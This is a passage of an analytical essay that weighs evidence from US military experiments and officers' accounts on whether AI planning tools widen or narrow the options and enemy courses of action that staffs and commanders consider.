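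The second round produced the unusable plans. Major General Robert Claude (no connection with the AI model) told reporters that the tools had produced more options than the people had, but that not all of the tools' options were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the tools were about 400 times faster per option, and adds that their errors were subtle and therefore harder to catch. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Claude's example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

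Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, was more enthusiastic and reported that the software was about as accurate as people. That is compatible with Claude's account if the people also made many mistakes, but at the same error rate, a tool that generates more options leaves planners more flawed ones to catch. Two companies' tools each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time before a possible fix. At that rate, about 90 of the 300 would be flawed, and an officer who spent a minute checking each of the 300 would need five hours per problem.

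In the third round, people's plans were sound 48% of the time, and the best tool's were sound twice as often. But the 48% is a poor guide to how trained planners normally perform. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the participants under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The people and the tools both got about 20 pages of briefing documents, which the people often forgot or misremembered under pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned up all the data and reworked the written material beforehand.

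The 97% is also the score of the best of seven teams' tools. If all seven tools produced sound plans 85% of the time, and assessors scored 20 plans from each, the highest score would average about 95% through luck alone. Luck could not explain the whole gap between the tool and people, but it is a reason to expect the same tool to score lower next time.

The third round also does not show that the tools had overcome the problem with weather. Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. A tool could have scored 97% without having to account for a particular sensor not working in cloud. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

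One lieutenant in the third round said the AI gave her team "a solid starting point to build from". Building on the AI's output is a sensible way to save time, but it could also introduce anchoring and fixation into a plan. The Air Force's published results don't show whether this happened, because they don't compare the finished plans with those of teams that started without AI output.

There is less evidence from MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team completed five or six tasks in the time one had taken a week earlier, but by then the team had also practiced for a week. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analyzed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). After another DASH round in July 2026, he said the experiments now included game theory and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. This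 work is closer to predicting an adversary, but Henley's release, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for accuracy or the number of options.

The Air Force counted only options for its own side. In the first round, for example, these ranged from striking a target to refuelling friendly aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. A staff could list 300 ways to attack a ship while considering only one thing the ship might do.

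### Officers planning with a language model

Exercises at staff colleges have dealt more directly with what the enemy will do. A volunteer team from Scale AI built Hermes, an experimental language model, for an exercise at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting and loaded it with an adversary's doctrine, the official guidance on how its forces fight. Jensen and Tadross report in *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (2023) that officers asked Hermes questions such as how a country uses its diesel submarines, and that the answers helped them develop enemy courses of action.

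The team recorded the questions officers asked and talked to the officers about their experience, but did not report testing whether the enemy courses of action were realistic or more varied than usual. Jensen and Tadross call the answers on doctrine "outstanding", but Tadross worked for Scale AI. They describe the project as a pilot, and it is best read as evidence of what planners wanted to ask.

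The US Army's Command and General Staff College made a more direct comparison. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how 14 students analysed a mission in about five hours, while two others using AI agents took two hours, including one hour to set up the agents. The saving in labour was much larger than the saving in time, with the pair using about 4 person-hours and the larger group about 70.

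One agent, specialised in the enemy, received the order, the intelligence annex and relevant doctrine, and described the enemy's likely dispositions, important targets and gaps in the intelligence. A second agent analysed tasks, constraints and the forces available, and a third combined the two analyses. According to the article, the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students'.

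The AI's briefing was rated 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% excluding the slides that relied on visuals. The section on the enemy and the terrain was rated 30%, mainly because the AI could describe maps but not draw them. It also left out some risk assessments because it had not been instructed to include them. The two-hour figure is therefore the time taken to produce a less complete briefing than the human one.

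A rating of 100% meant an exact match with the human product, so equivalence is a poor measure of foresight. If the agent had suggested a plausible enemy move that all 14 students missed, its rating would presumably have gone down. The comparison also covered only mission analysis, the second step of the Army's planning process, and ended before any enemy moved, so it did not show which team had understood the enemy better.

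The article acknowledges that polished AI output could lead to automation bias and hide disagreements that a human staff would bring out in debate. It says that human review and training reduce these risks. That may be right, but the experiment didn't measure the risks or whether review and training reduce them.

In the 2024–25 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College also gave a small number of students a language model for four planning exercises and looked at when they chose to use it. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, found from surveys and the vendor's usage data that students relied on it most in the early stages, when they were coming up with ideas. Fewer students used it later, but those who did reported better answers. Chapa and Cantu suggest that these students had simply persisted long enough to get good results.

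This pattern matters for option narrowing because a staff decides in the early stage which possibilities to examine. Students also preferred to use the model outside their own field. One artillery officer was much keener to consult it when the exercise gave him an unfamiliar job. He had more to learn in that job, but he was also less likely to notice a subtle mistake like the infrared weapon in cloud.

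The way the teams worked gave some protection, since students often settled questions by talking to each other without the model. Chapa and Cantu treat this as an obstacle to adoption and recommend set points at which teams must consult the model. Such checkpoints could expose a staff to ideas it had missed, but they could also replace several officers' different guesses with one shared answer. The surveys and usage rates aren't enough to determine which would happen more often.

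### Coherent plans that leave priorities unsettled

In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026), Christopher Denzel, a Marine Corps planner at US Forces Japan, describes using models in real campaign planning. His team worked mostly on classified networks, with Claude Sonnet running inside Maven. The models quickly produced orderly, defensible plans, which caused a new problem. A plan can give every objective its own line of effort without anyone deciding which should take priority when there are not enough ships for all of them.

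Denzel thinks better prompts or data can't fix this, because commanders choose their priorities rather than discover them. He has seen staffs treat coherent AI recommendations as an acceptable substitute for a decision. Before AI, writing a coherent plan took so long that planners had to dwell on the difficult issues.

His team found a better use for the models when it tried to define the command's own purpose. Each account the models wrote made sense, but only by playing down one of the command's roles. The planners compared where the accounts failed and recommended that the commander accept three separate roles instead of forcing them into one hierarchy. Because drafts took little effort to produce, the team could write several and throw them away, which seems to have widened the discussion in this case.

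The same method could work on an adversary. A staff could ask for several accounts of what Beijing wants and look for evidence that each fails to explain. But Denzel's article is one planner's testimony. It doesn't compare his team with a staff working without AI, and the problem his team solved was about its own side. The article is good evidence that the danger and the remedy both exist, but it doesn't show how common they are.

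### Options that never reach the commander

In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that the main danger comes before the commander judges anything, when a system shows only one target and the commander never gets to consider the others. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, where the commander can at least see the alternatives.

The two problems need different remedies. Suppose the best option reaches the commander 80% of the time, and the commander picks it 75% of the time when it does. The commander then chooses the best option 60% of the time. Perfect training against automation bias could raise this only to 80%, because the commander would still not see the best option in the other 20% of cases.

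Talbert therefore wants doctrine to require that systems show competing hypotheses and alternative targets, even when this takes longer. He also suggests hiding the AI's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement. That could reduce anchoring, but it would not supply a missing option.

His evidence is a set of examples rather than a measurement. He admits that one of them, the Patriot accidents of 2003, doesn't fit his argument, because the crews could see the contrary evidence and gave it too little weight. A training exercise in which he played the enemy fits better. An AI system monitoring a hotel's cameras gave a video feed low priority because a man slipping out of a side door had lowered his head and put on a simple disguise. An analyst found him only by rewinding the footage after another sensor suggested he had left. The incident shows that filtering can hide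 exactly what an opponent wants hidden, but not how often that happens.

Supporters reply that the tools add options. Ohlund says machines can explore many courses of action and keep choices open as a battle develops. Garinet and Murphy (2026) argue in *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* that AI could also confront officers with a wider range of enemy behaviour in training. They say exercises often have a scripted opponent, so officers learn how to beat the exercise. This too is an argument, not a trial result.

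The Air Force's figures support part of the reply. The tools produced far more options than the human teams, which came up with only three each in the second round. A commander who relies on people is therefore also choosing from a filtered list and can't see what was left out, so Talbert's argument needs evidence that a machine leaves out more of what matters. It might, because officers in different headquarters probably overlook different things, while headquarters that share a model could all overlook the same one.

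But a large set of options can have little variety. For example, ten aircraft, six weapons and five routes give 300 ways to strike the same ship, and a staff could review all 300 without considering whether to strike it at all. The Air Force reported how many solutions the tools produced and how many were valid, but not how many differed in ways that would matter to a commander.

Producing more options can also make filtering more important. No one can read 300 plans in a crisis, so the tool's ranking determines which few get attention. In MASH, one tool recommended possible actions, a second ranked the forces that could carry them out, and a third built plans starting from the top of the list. If each stage had a 90% chance of keeping the option a commander would have preferred, that option would reach the commander about 73% of the time (0.9³). Ohlund wants the computers to prepare a "menu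 of decisions" for the commander. Checking Talbert's claim would require a record of the options the tools left out, and the Air Force has not published one.

### Planning in one tradition

A model could also narrow a staff's view of the enemy by how it defines the problem. Anders Sookermany and Thomas Slensvik, who teach at Norway's military staff college, argue in *Military Operational Thinking in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that current AI fits best with one Anglo-American planning method. In that method, planners identify the enemy's "centre of gravity", a main source of strength, and break it down into capabilities and vulnerabilities until they find a decisive point to attack.

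Other armed forces have thought differently. In the German tradition, commanders find the decisive focus through judgement as the battle develops. Soviet planners aimed to put sustained pressure on the enemy's whole system, and Chinese doctrine emphasises disrupting the opponent's system. A planner who looks for a single decisive point in such an opponent may choose one that matters little to it. A model's forecast could go wrong in the same way if it predicts that Beijing will defend whatever an American staff would consider vital.

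Sookermany and Slensvik have seen student teams using standard procedures converge quickly on similar plans. When they asked teams to consider how the adversary's leaders understood risk, or what kept the adversary's system going, the teams often came to different conclusions. This is evidence that standard procedures can narrow thinking. But they don't report comparing teams with and without AI, so their observations can't show that AI makes the narrowing worse.

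The other accounts show how a model might misread the enemy. The Army college gave its agents American field manuals, and Denzel found that models would neatly apply doctrine to a problem it didn't fit. The 14 students in the Army comparison also worked from those manuals, so they could have misread the enemy in the same way as the AI, which would have raised the AI's equivalence rating.

The bias may not be permanent, because designers can also give a model the adversary's doctrine, as Hermes's designers did. That could correct some misreadings, but only where the opponent follows its doctrine. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, points out that predictions based on an enemy's doctrine and recent operations rely on the past, so they can't anticipate when it will act unconventionally. For example, a model given all the relevant Chinese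 manuals could describe in detail how China would run a blockade and still miss a decision to try something the manuals don't cover.
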